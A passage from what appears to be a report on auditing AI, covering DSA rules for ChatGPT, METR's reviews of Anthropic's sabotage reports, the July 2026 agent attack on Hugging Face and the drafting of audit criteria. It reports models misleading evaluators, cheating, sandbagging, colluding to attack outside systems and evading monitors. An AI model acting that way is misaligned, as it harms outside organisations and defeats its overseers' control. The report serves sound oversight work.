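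Two developments could give auditors firmer criteria. In November 2025 the EU's national regulators and the Commission published their first joint report on the most common systemic risks and measures to reduce them, which UKE's *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025) summarises. An auditor could ask why a platform had not adopted one of those measures. *Doing Audits Right?* examines sampling as a way to base audits on actual content. If an auditor drew 2,000 random posts that a platform had shown to minors, and lawyers found 40 of them illegal, the estimated share would be 2%, plus or minus about 0.6 percentage points. Sampling works less well for harms that the law does not define, since lawyers can identify an illegal post more reliably than a post that damages someone's self-esteem.

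### ChatGPT comes under the Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", which brings it under the Act's extra duties for the biggest services. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* calls it the first AI chatbot with this status. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The extra duties, including a yearly outside audit, apply from January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT has not yet had a DSA audit, and one is unlikely to be published before 2028.

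It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT the audit will cover. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission calls it a "hybrid service" and counts it as a search engine because it answers questions partly by searching the web. Many conversations, however, involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the decision does not appear to distinguish between ChatGPT's functions, and that the Commission has not yet decided whether or how to designate the chat function separately. They see a case for including the chat function in the audit anyway, because the Act also requires a service to assess risks from its "related systems".

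The audit's scope matters most for the harms in this section. People who become dependent on ChatGPT probably do so mostly through chatting rather than searching. If OpenAI and its auditor settle on a search-only scope, the auditor could examine how ChatGPT chooses and cites news sources, and report on elections and media diversity, without reading any conversations with lonely users. The law already lists mental well-being among the risks to assess, and a broader scope would let the auditor request the usage logs and run the goodbye test described above.

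Outside researchers may be the first to assess these harms. Once the duties apply, researchers vetted by regulators can request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and judge whether its measures against them are adequate. Vermeulen and Lemoine point to a precedent at Google, whose search engine the Act already covers. The research group AlgorithmWatch is using the right to request data to investigate whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites.

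## Testing for dangerous capabilities and loss of control

Few of the ethical harms above have an agreed test, but governments, developers and non-profit groups do test the most capable models for dangerous abilities and report precise numbers. A model can pass such a test and still be dangerous. To interpret a pass, an auditor needs to know what the model can do, what it tends to do, whether the safeguards around it hold, and how the developer uses it internally.

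### Four questions about cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests what advanced models can do by giving them hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts these tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. The levels help an auditor interpret a score. A model that can do only apprentice tasks might save a skilled attacker some time, while one that can do expert tasks could give a beginner abilities that normally take years to learn.

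The Institute has also tested propensity. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the Institute had put a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra into a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which detect and block help with attacks, switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other organisations install) against targets outside the scope of its task, without being asked to. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

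The increase could mean two different things, because:

share of runs with a completed attack = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose both models attempted the attack in 60% of runs. The older one would then have succeeded in about 10% of its attempts and the newer one in about 49%, so the newer model would be more skilled but no more inclined to attack. If both were instead equally skilled, the newer one would have attempted the attack more than four times as often. Better isolation of the test network helps in both cases, but only the second case suggests that training has made the model's behaviour worse. An auditor should therefore ask for the numbers of both attempted and completed attacks.

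The testers had switched the classifiers off, so the test does not show whether the safeguards hold. To find out, a skilled team would turn the classifiers back on and count how often it could still get help with an attack. Developers also need safeguards against their own agents. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent three weeks in summer 2026 testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses.

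A model can be riskier inside the company that developed it than outside, because staff and testers may use a version that lacks the classifiers in the customer version and is connected to the company's code and servers. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes examining three aspects of internal use: the developer's record of internal incidents, including whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse behaviour; whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected; and how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable models.

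METR tried a version of this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' attempts to find and stop them. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

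### Why a good result may not mean a safe model

A test can only reveal the capabilities that testers draw out of a model, a process called *elicitation*. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic said it had no confidence in the result of one of its sabotage tests of Claude Opus 4.6 because it had elicited so little from the model. Stronger methods include training the model further on the task and removing its usual restrictions. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning.

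Even with good elicitation, testers can miss rare behaviour if they do only a modest number of runs. If an agent does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, a tester who runs it 250 times has a 78% chance of never seeing it. A company whose agents complete a million tasks a month would see the behaviour about 1,000 times a month.

Models can also become too capable for a test to measure. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by METR's definition, so its time horizon depends heavily on how cheating is scored. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers the higher figure beyond the range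 its test can measure reliably. The test is therefore little help to an auditor who wants to show that a model cannot do month-long projects. The auditor would need harder tasks and a rule for cheating that the testers set in advance.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that this has become more common and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says, in listing its limitations, that the company may underestimate this "evaluation awareness". According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic also thinks a model could deliberately underperform to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. More realistic tests should help, but Anthropic accepts that its methods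 for measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect. Without a reliable measure, auditors cannot simply correct test scores for evaluation awareness.

Developers keep changing their systems after testing them. A result for a model without internet access no longer applies once an engineer connects it to the internet. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them changes. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. This would work best for recorded changes, such as new permissions, because gradual shifts in how staff use a model are harder to notice.

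### METR's review of the sabotage report

METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 is one of the most detailed public examples of an outside assessment of these questions. It followed METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered two older models. Anthropic defined sabotage risk as the risk of autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It described eight ways this could happen:

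- underperforming on safety research across many tasks
- sabotaging particular pieces of safety research
- inserting hidden weaknesses in code to help future misaligned models
- poisoning the training data of future models
- copying itself out of the company and operating independently
- running inside the company without permission
- sabotaging research at other large AI developers that use it
- sabotaging decisions in major governments

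For each of these, Anthropic listed what would prevent it and argued that Opus 4.6 added little risk. It supported the whole argument with four general claims:

1. Its training was relatively unlikely to give a model coherent, dangerous goals of its own.
2. Its alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of the model's behaviour, had found no evidence of such goals.
3. Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment.
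4. The model's limited ability to reason covertly and carry out long plans would make it very hard to do ambitious harm under the company's security and monitoring.

On 11 February 2026 Anthropic gave a small METR team its unredacted sabotage risk report, including five passages it planned to withhold from the public, and a draft critique by its own staff. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also used some unpublished results and METR's earlier measurements of the model, which METR had collected for other purposes.

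METR asked more than two dozen questions, and the answers changed its assessment in both directions. For example, Anthropic had scanned Opus 4.6's training environments for anything that rewarded seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them and that people had checked these instead. METR then downgraded a significant issue to a minor one. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in a test of whether the model could do suspicious side tasks unnoticed, which meant that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more likely to expect undetected errors in other experiments.

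METR rated each claim on whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. The first of its two major disagreements was about how well the alignment assessment could detect misbehaviour. METR expected models to recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, and it knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for the previous model, although it had used different infrastructure and detection methods for the two models.

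In its ratings, METR distinguished a test result from its meaning. It agreed that the assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but was "uncertain" about the claim that the model could not have hidden them. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had reported its results accurately would not have assessed whether the model could have hidden such goals.

The other major disagreement was over the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR pointed out that three had originally thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. It recommended tests that could set an upper limit on the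 model's abilities, and expected such tests to still be feasible for current models.

METR also recommended monitoring close to 100% of the sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead of about 10%. If an agent misbehaved in five sessions, monitoring a random 10% of all sessions would have a 41% chance of including at least one of the five.

Overall, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence looks weaker now. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's system in January, before METR began its review. This happened during a test, so METR's statement about public use was still correct. But it shows that an absence of known incidents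 depends partly on how thoroughly the company has looked for them.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's first draft, and METR then removed two significant and six minor issues from its review. METR had also only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic's first claim in February, but fully agreed in March. METR published both versions of the review and recommends the earlier one because it covers the report as originally received (METR, 2026). This is similar to the arrangement suggested earlier for the résumé software, in which the auditor publishes the results from before and after a repair.

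Anthropic could have vetoed the review. METR says that Anthropic used its editorial rights only to have METR reword one minor point about the model's training, and that no major conclusion depended on the detail this removed. METR accepts no payment for such work, although developers give it free access to their models.

### Reviews since March

METR's next review, in May, was more critical. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR considered too small and too crude, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all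 of the work. METR still accepted the conclusion, but based on its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

In August, Anthropic published a report covering Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese trade report. In controlled tests, Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about its work and shut down a competing agent.

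METR has reviewed two parts of Anthropic's Risk Report, with very different access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had a right of veto but made no redactions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the newsletter author thezvi, summarises what appears to be this review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

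For its review of the part on automated research, METR had a private version of the report and extensive internal data. *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, from the Swedish news site Omni, reports that METR had access for eleven weeks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

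In a related study, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's acknowledgement that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. METR is therefore a better-informed reviewer than it was in March, but outsiders can check less of its reasoning.

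In March, May and November, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low while disputing part of the case for it. This is more reassuring about those models than about the method, because some of METR's confidence came from the absence of incidents or from the limits of what a model could do at the time, and neither will necessarily apply to the next model. Reviews with deep access also take a long time. METR published the November review almost four months after the date of the models it assessed, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in between.

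### The July 2026 break-in

The model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents, which had been taking a cybersecurity evaluation, had probably carried out the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 joined the attack.

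METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. Kumari reports that OpenAI gave a similar account, saying the models had become focused on solving the evaluation. So a test meant to measure the agents' abilities also revealed something about their propensities. Testing one agent at a time would probably not have revealed that they would cooperate on an attack.

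The incident also exposed a conflict in testing. Testers switch off a model's safeguards to learn the most it can do, but this leaves the test environment as the main protection for everyone else. A flaw in that environment becomes more dangerous as models become more capable.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of outside organisations. All four happened in evaluations that the same outside partner had built. The testers told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected the models to the open internet.

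People disagree about how to interpret these cases. According to a critic whom thezvi cites, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the cases were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retracted the letter. The configuration error explains how the models could reach real systems. It also makes their behaviour weaker evidence of a willingness to attack real targets, since they had been told that the targets were not real. But an agent that wrongly believes it is in a test can do real damage, so a developer needs to know how its models behave when signs of a real system contradict their instructions.

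Auditors can learn from Anthropic's search for such cases because the first attempt was incomplete. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling material to share with METR, it discovered that it had missed some transcripts, and it found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

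The later search is much stronger evidence than the first, but it still depends on one of Anthropic's own models to recognise misconduct by other models. An auditor could check it by having people read a random sample of the 9.2 million and another of those the first stage rejected. The prospect of outside review helped in this case before the review had started. The history also suggests that an auditor should ask how a company knows its records are complete before asking what it found in them.

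### Which criteria would have led an auditor to the test environment

The table lists the main instruments as they stood in July 2026, when the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face.

| Instrument | Position in July 2026 | Would it have led an auditor to the test environment? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Only if the company had included its test systems in the certified scope and identified an escape as a risk |
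| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Not yet applicable | No; they concern systems intended for listed uses |
| EU Code of Practice | Applied to developers that had signed | Partly; it names loss of control, but outside evaluators mainly test the model |
| California, SB 53 | In force | No; it required no independent audit |
| New York and Illinois laws | Not yet in force | No |
| AIUC-1 | Voluntary | No; it covers agents that companies offer to customers |

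The EU Code came closest, because it requires signatories to assess the risks of cyberattack and loss of control. A curious evaluator might have asked how the company contains a model during testing, but the evaluator's task was to measure the model, and an evaluation can be accurate even if the network around it is insecure. The Commission also could not fine these developers until 2 August, about three weeks after the attack.

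Company safety frameworks were no more likely to help. Stelling and colleagues had found that the frameworks' safeguards against loss of control mostly described future research, so an auditor who held a developer to its own framework would have had little to check. In Anthropic's cases, even an auditor with full access to the developer might have missed the problem, because an outside partner had built the faulty environment.

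METR's review of the four companies' internal agents, four months before the attack, was probably the best opportunity. It examined whether agents could run without permission and whether the companies would notice. But it was a pilot without legal force, and any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR also acknowledges that, partly to preserve its working relationships, it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment.

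Since July, developers have made more claims that an auditor could check. Anthropic's August report describes how it isolates and monitors its models during training and evaluations. The White House Accord requires signatories to watch for models that access systems in unintended ways "during training and deployment". A cybersecurity evaluation is arguably neither, so an auditor should ask whether the company also monitors its models during those evaluations. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) discusses the Hugging Face attack alongside industry-wide patterns, so an auditor should probably not treat the attack as a problem unique to OpenAI.

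### Rules written before agents

Galdon Clavell and colleagues see a structural gap in governance because the major regulations predate the deployment of AI as agents. The dates support this view. NIST published its framework in January 2023 and its generative AI profile in July 2024, and the EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Companies have since given models far more freedom to act.

An older law can still cover AI agents. The AI Act's definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", and an agent that ranks job applicants would fall under employment like any other hiring software. The contents of the rules are better evidence of whether they leave agents out than their dates. Cooperation between agents was central to the July attack, yet hardly any of the US federal documents that Hung and colleagues scored mention interactions between AI systems, and *Bench-2-CoP*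 found no public benchmark questions on collusion between them.

Many criteria also assume that an auditor can judge a system by its individual outputs. Suppose an agent at the résumé vendor is allowed to read applications, search a database, write notes and send emails. It looks up one applicant's medical history, summarises it in a note, and emails the note to another applicant. Each action is within the agent's permissions, so an auditor who checked them one at a time might pass them all. The auditor would have to examine the whole sequence to find the leak.

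The three newer state laws mention models that evade control, but their casualty and damage thresholds still exclude most intrusions by agents. Regulators can amend the existing rules, interpret them more broadly, or write new ones.

*Amending* a law gives a new duty the same force and penalties as existing duties. It is probably the only way to fix the state laws' definition of catastrophe, since no reasonable reading of "more than 50 people" includes an intrusion that injures nobody. But reopening a law gives its opponents a chance to weaken it. When the EU amended the AI Act in 2026, it postponed the requirements for high-risk systems by more than a year.

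*Interpreting* the existing text is usually faster. The Commission did this when it classified ChatGPT as a search engine under the 2022 Digital Services Act. It could also explain that a developer's duties on loss of control apply while a model is being tested, and that several agents working together count as part of the risk from one model. But interpretation can leave the scope of an audit unclear, and nobody yet knows how much of ChatGPT the audit will cover. It can also narrow a law, as happened when New York City's department defined which hiring tools "substantially assist" an employer's decision.

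*Writing new rules* lets regulators address agents directly, including their permissions, interactions and test environments, but it is slow. Illinois passed its audit law in 2026, but the audits start in 2028, and a rule that defines today's agents in detail could be out of date by then. Private standards such as AIUC-1 can change every quarter, but they bind only the companies that choose them.

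Interpreting existing rules seems the best first step in the EU, where the Code already names loss of control and the Commission can now impose fines. It would do less in the United States, where the state laws' high thresholds need amending. The case for a new rule is clearest for test environments, because none of the instruments in the table clearly requires anyone outside the company to inspect them, and developers will keep switching off safeguards to test what their models can do.

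## Writing audit criteria for risks that have not yet appeared

A rule that made outsiders inspect test environments would guard against a repeat of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but the next serious failure may start elsewhere. Criteria for harms that nobody has yet recorded are hard to write because an auditor must still be able to judge whether they have been met. Manheim and colleagues doubt that fixed standards can do this for AI at all. Events since 2025 support some of their four reasons better than others.

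### Four reasons why fixed standards fail

*Models change* faster than standards do. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and gained the ability to read and produce images. Manheim and colleagues conclude that a standard suited to ChatGPT at its launch in 2022 would have been inadequate by the end of 2023. The same problem affected METR, a specialist tester, in 2026. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that would take a skilled person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of its results, has warned since 8 May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A standard that prescribed January's tasks would have needed a revision within four months. The speed of change is therefore a good argument against fixing capability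 tests in a standard. It is a poor one against fixing criteria about outcomes, since a measure like the impact ratio works as well on a new hiring model as on an old one.

*Capabilities emerge* that nobody planned. For example, image generators learned to write legible text inside pictures, so auditors of image models may now have to check for biased language, which used to concern only language models. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether drafters of audit criteria can foresee such changes. METR found that the length of task a model can complete grew through 2025 at a rate consistent with earlier years, so a careful drafter could have expected models to handle much longer tasks. Particular behaviours were harder to foresee. A drafter could not have predicted from the trend in task lengths that GPT-6 Astra would complete unrequested supply-chain attacks in simulation far more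 often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

*People find new ways to use a model.* Developers assumed that a model which only produced text could not carry out a multi-step project. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a language model together to pursue one. Manheim and colleagues noted in the 2024 version of their paper that even OpenAI's continuous monitoring had not pointed to agents built on GPT-3.5 before they appeared. The July 2026 attack, in which hundreds of agents cooperated, looks similar, except that people had foreseen the danger. More than a year earlier, the 2025 version of the same paper had named cooperation between AI systems as a danger that seemed about to arrive, but hardly anyone had turned it into a criterion.

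*A model's surroundings change* even when the model does not. A coding model that is no help to bioterrorists today may become dangerous once biological design software improves. The configuration error behind Anthropic's four incidents is another example, because a one-time test of the models would not have revealed it. A fixed rule that would have been as useful in 2023 as in 2026 could have revealed it: "Before each evaluation, someone other than the builder tries to reach the internet from inside the test network."

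Manheim and colleagues argue that fixed standards can do harm. A numerical limit tends to become a target, because a company that pays for each improvement has a reason to stop just inside the limit. A vendor held to an impact ratio of 0.8, for example, gains little from reaching 0.95. Published tests also leak into training data, and selection effects can make a test unreliable even if it doesn't leak. They cite FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems written for the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had undisclosed access to the problems. They also worry that developers who repeatedly test advanced models against simple audits could teach the models to deceive auditors.

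These are reasons to keep tests private and replace them often, but they are weaker reasons to do without fixed requirements, because an auditor with no requirement can only describe what a company does. Brundage and colleagues recommend durable goals with changing practices, as in financial auditing, where a general standard sets out what an auditor must achieve and leaves much of the method open. Within a single criterion, the description of the harm can likewise stay the same for years while the test and the number attached to it change on a schedule.

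### Hazard analysis and probabilities

Drafters have several ways to look for harms before they happen. *Probabilistic risk assessment*, which became prominent during the Apollo space programme, estimates how likely a chain of failures is and how bad the result would be. Nuclear engineers use it to find the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, turn it into a procedure for AI systems:

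1. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and the tools it can use, and list the hazards that each could create.
2. For each hazard, they trace the path from the system to the harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.
3. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and write down their evidence and assumptions.
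4. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

The first step is the most useful for anticipating risks because it starts from what a system can do rather than what has gone wrong before. An assessor who listed everything an agent could reach from inside a test network would have had to ask whether it could reach the internet.

The arithmetic shows both the value and the limits of the method. Take an agent that completes a million tasks a year. It tries to exceed its permissions once in 10,000 tasks, the access controls fail to stop it one time in 50, and the monitoring misses one breach in four. The expected number of undetected breaches is:

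1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/50 × 1/4 = 0.5 a year

If the company knows each of the three rates only to within a tenfold band centred on these figures, the expected number of breaches could be anywhere from one in 63 years to 16 a year. The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but an agent capable of getting past the access controls may also be able to avoid the monitor. If it always does, the expected number rises from 0.5 to 2 a year. The calculation is therefore more useful for deciding which rate to measure next than for judging whether the agent is safe.

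Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not fully carry over to AI. Engineers can combine the failure rates of a power station's generators and breakers, but a neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates, and there is little history of AI failures. An AI system can also find new ways to fail, which they compare to a control system whose logic might rewrite itself during operation. They suggest leaving an ample margin for risks that nobody has thought of, though no calculation can determine how large it should be.

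### Panels and recorded forecasts

Experts can estimate a risk when there are no data. The Delphi study of sector vulnerability collected answers anonymously, which reduces the influence of senior colleagues. A badly run survey can increase that influence, as METR feared had happened in Anthropic's survey of its employees.

The way a panel combines its answers can also hide important disagreement. If nine experts put the chance of a harm at 1 in 10,000 and one puts it at 1 in 10, the median is 1 in 10,000 but the average is about 1 in 100, and the two figures could justify very different criteria. A panel should therefore publish the spread of its answers and the tenth expert's reasoning. That expert may be wrong about the probability but still have noticed a way the harm could happen that an auditor can easily test.

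Manheim and colleagues propose that a developer record, before training, what it expects a model to be able to do, so that evaluators can compare the finished model with the forecast. If the model does more than expected, the developer overestimated how well it understood the model. If the model does less, it may be weaker than forecast, or the evaluators may have failed to draw out its abilities. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors likewise register their questions, measures and conditions for success before seeing any results, as scientists do in many fields.

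One forecast from 2026 shows how quickly such statements can fail. Researchers measured the length of task that models can complete without writing out their reasoning, which matters because some monitors work by reading that reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they forecast that this length could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("no-CoT" means without a chain of thought), estimates that GPT-6 Astra probably manages 15 to 40 minutes already. The new estimate is rough because Astra scored 98% or more on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the researchers had to add ten invented ones with longer tasks to get any estimate. But even the bottom of their wider range, 8 minutes, exceeds what they had expected by 2028.

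A failed forecast is still useful to an auditor, who could respond to this one by bringing forward the next review of any monitor that relies on written reasoning. Companies may try to avoid failure by forecasting ranges so wide that no result could fall outside them. Auditors can discourage this by tracking how often results do fall outside. If a developer forecasts 20 abilities, using ranges it expects to be right 80% of the time, there should be about four misses. Twelve misses would suggest overconfidence, although one surprising model can cause several at once. No misses over several models would suggest that the ranges are too wide to be of much use.

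### Thresholds, expiry dates and old incidents

Drafters can write audit criteria for a risk before it appears by setting a capability threshold and stating what the developer must do once a model reaches it. For example, a criterion can set out the developer's duties once a model can guide a novice through a difficult laboratory step, without predicting when that will happen. Company safety frameworks already work this way. Manheim and colleagues also propose that auditors test partly trained versions of a model, because a capability may increase suddenly during training and the developer may need new safeguards before training ends.

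Thresholds fail when nobody has imagined the capability, or when the test cannot measure capability as high as the threshold. A company may also add safeguards to a high-risk system until it can argue that the system falls below the company's own threshold. Manheim and colleagues criticise an early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for allowing this. An auditor can limit this problem by reporting separate results for the model before and after the safeguards are added.

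Safety cases address a different weakness, that a sound conclusion can become unsound without anyone noticing. A developer can attach an expiry condition to each assumption in the argument, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audit findings. As precedents, they cite rules that require organisations with information-security certificates to keep their controls working continuously, and aviation organisations to apply to amend an approval when a change means they no longer meet its requirements.

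The drafter has to choose a short list of changes that void the safety case, and revise the list when some other change turns out to cause harm. AI developers change their systems far more often than airlines do, and AI auditors lack the thresholds accountants have for what counts as a material change. If every edit to an agent's instructions voided the safety case, it would be void most of the time, and staff would learn to ignore the warnings. But if only a new model voided it, a company could connect an old model to its payment system without a review.

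Brundage and colleagues checked their four risk categories against past incidents. This is an easy way to test a framework, but it covers only harms that somebody has already reported. The July attack then tested the categories on an event they had not been fitted to. They covered it, since an attack that nobody ordered counts as unintended behaviour, but that category is so broad that it would include almost any misconduct by an agent.

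Drafters can make the replay harder by writing the criteria using only incidents up to the end of 2025. They can then check, for each serious incident of 2026, whether an auditor following the criteria as written would have gathered evidence about its cause. The instruments in force in July did badly on this test.

### Drafting one criterion

In a hypothetical example, a developer's agents write and run code on its own servers and complete two million tasks a quarter. An early draft of an audit criterion for these agents reads, "Agents stay within their authorised scope." An auditor cannot apply this, because nobody has written down what the scope is, what counts as leaving it or how often is too often. The drafters can fix it in six steps, illustrated here with invented figures.

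The hazard is that an agent, alone or with others, takes an action or reaches a system that its written authorisation does not list. The authorisation lists the permitted systems, data and actions for each type of task, and who may receive each type of data. An agent that emails a medical record to the wrong person has exceeded its authorisation, even if it had permission to read the record and to send email. The criterion covers training and evaluation as well as ordinary work, because the 2026 incidents happened during tests.

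For the indicator, the developer counts attempted and completed breaches separately. If it counted only completed breaches, an agent that tried constantly and failed would look safe until a safeguard broke. The drafters also define a serious breach as one that reaches another organisation's systems, switches off monitoring or conceals what the agent did.

*Threshold.* The limit is one attempt in 10,000 tasks. At two million tasks a quarter, that allows 200 attempts, or about three each working day, which a small team can investigate one by one. If there is a single serious breach, the criterion is not met, whatever the rate. The developer must also publish the measured rate so that readers can see whether it is approaching the limit.

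The threshold determines how much testing the auditor needs. An agent that makes one attempt in 10,000 tasks would make at least one in 30,000 test runs with a probability of 95%:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.95

If the auditor sees no attempt in 30,000 runs, they can be 95% confident that the agent meets the limit. With 3,000 runs, they could rule out only rates above 1 in 1,000. The test is strict, because an agent with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would still fail about a quarter of the time. A developer can agree to a longer test that allows one or two attempts, but only before the first run. Otherwise it could keep testing until it got a lucky result.

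To gather evidence, the auditor chooses the test tasks, and the developer agrees not to look at them, keep them or train on them. Some runs involve groups of agents that can exchange messages, because testing one agent alone can't reveal cooperation between agents. The auditor also stages 50 breaches on the live system without warning the monitoring team. If the monitor catches 45 of them, it probably misses about one in ten real attempts, so 90 logged attempts suggest about 100 actual ones. That estimate will be too low if real breaches are harder to spot than staged ones.

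The auditor can check each source against the other. A hundred attempts in two million live tasks is 1 in 20,000, which is consistent with none in 30,000 test runs. If the live rate were 1 in 2,000, the auditor should suspect that the agents recognise the tests or that the tests are too easy.

The audit result expires after 90 days. It expires earlier if the developer changes the model, gives the agents a new tool or permission, moves them to a new environment (including one a contractor built), lets larger groups of agents communicate than the auditor tested, or discovers a serious breach. Once the result expires, the developer may describe the criterion only as "not currently shown to be met".

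A named executive is responsible for the agents, approves the authorisations, has the power to stop every agent, and signs the quarterly result. The executive's bonus does not depend on release dates. The auditor runs a drill and records the time from the first alert until the agents stop. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings, and a signature might make executives more careful too.

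The finished criterion fits in a short table.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An agent, alone or with others, acts outside its written authorisation, in use, training or evaluation |
| Indicator | Attempts per 10,000 tasks; completed breaches; serious breaches |
| Threshold | At most 1 attempt in 10,000 tasks, with 95% confidence; no serious breaches |
| Evidence | 30,000 private test runs, some with groups of agents; live logs; 50 staged breaches |
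| Expiry | 90 days, or a listed change |
| Person responsible | A named executive who can stop the agents and signs the result |

This criterion would have led an auditor to the network from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and to the unapproved board where they exchanged messages. But its drafters already knew about the attack, so this is weak evidence that the criterion works. Looking for harms it would miss is a better test.

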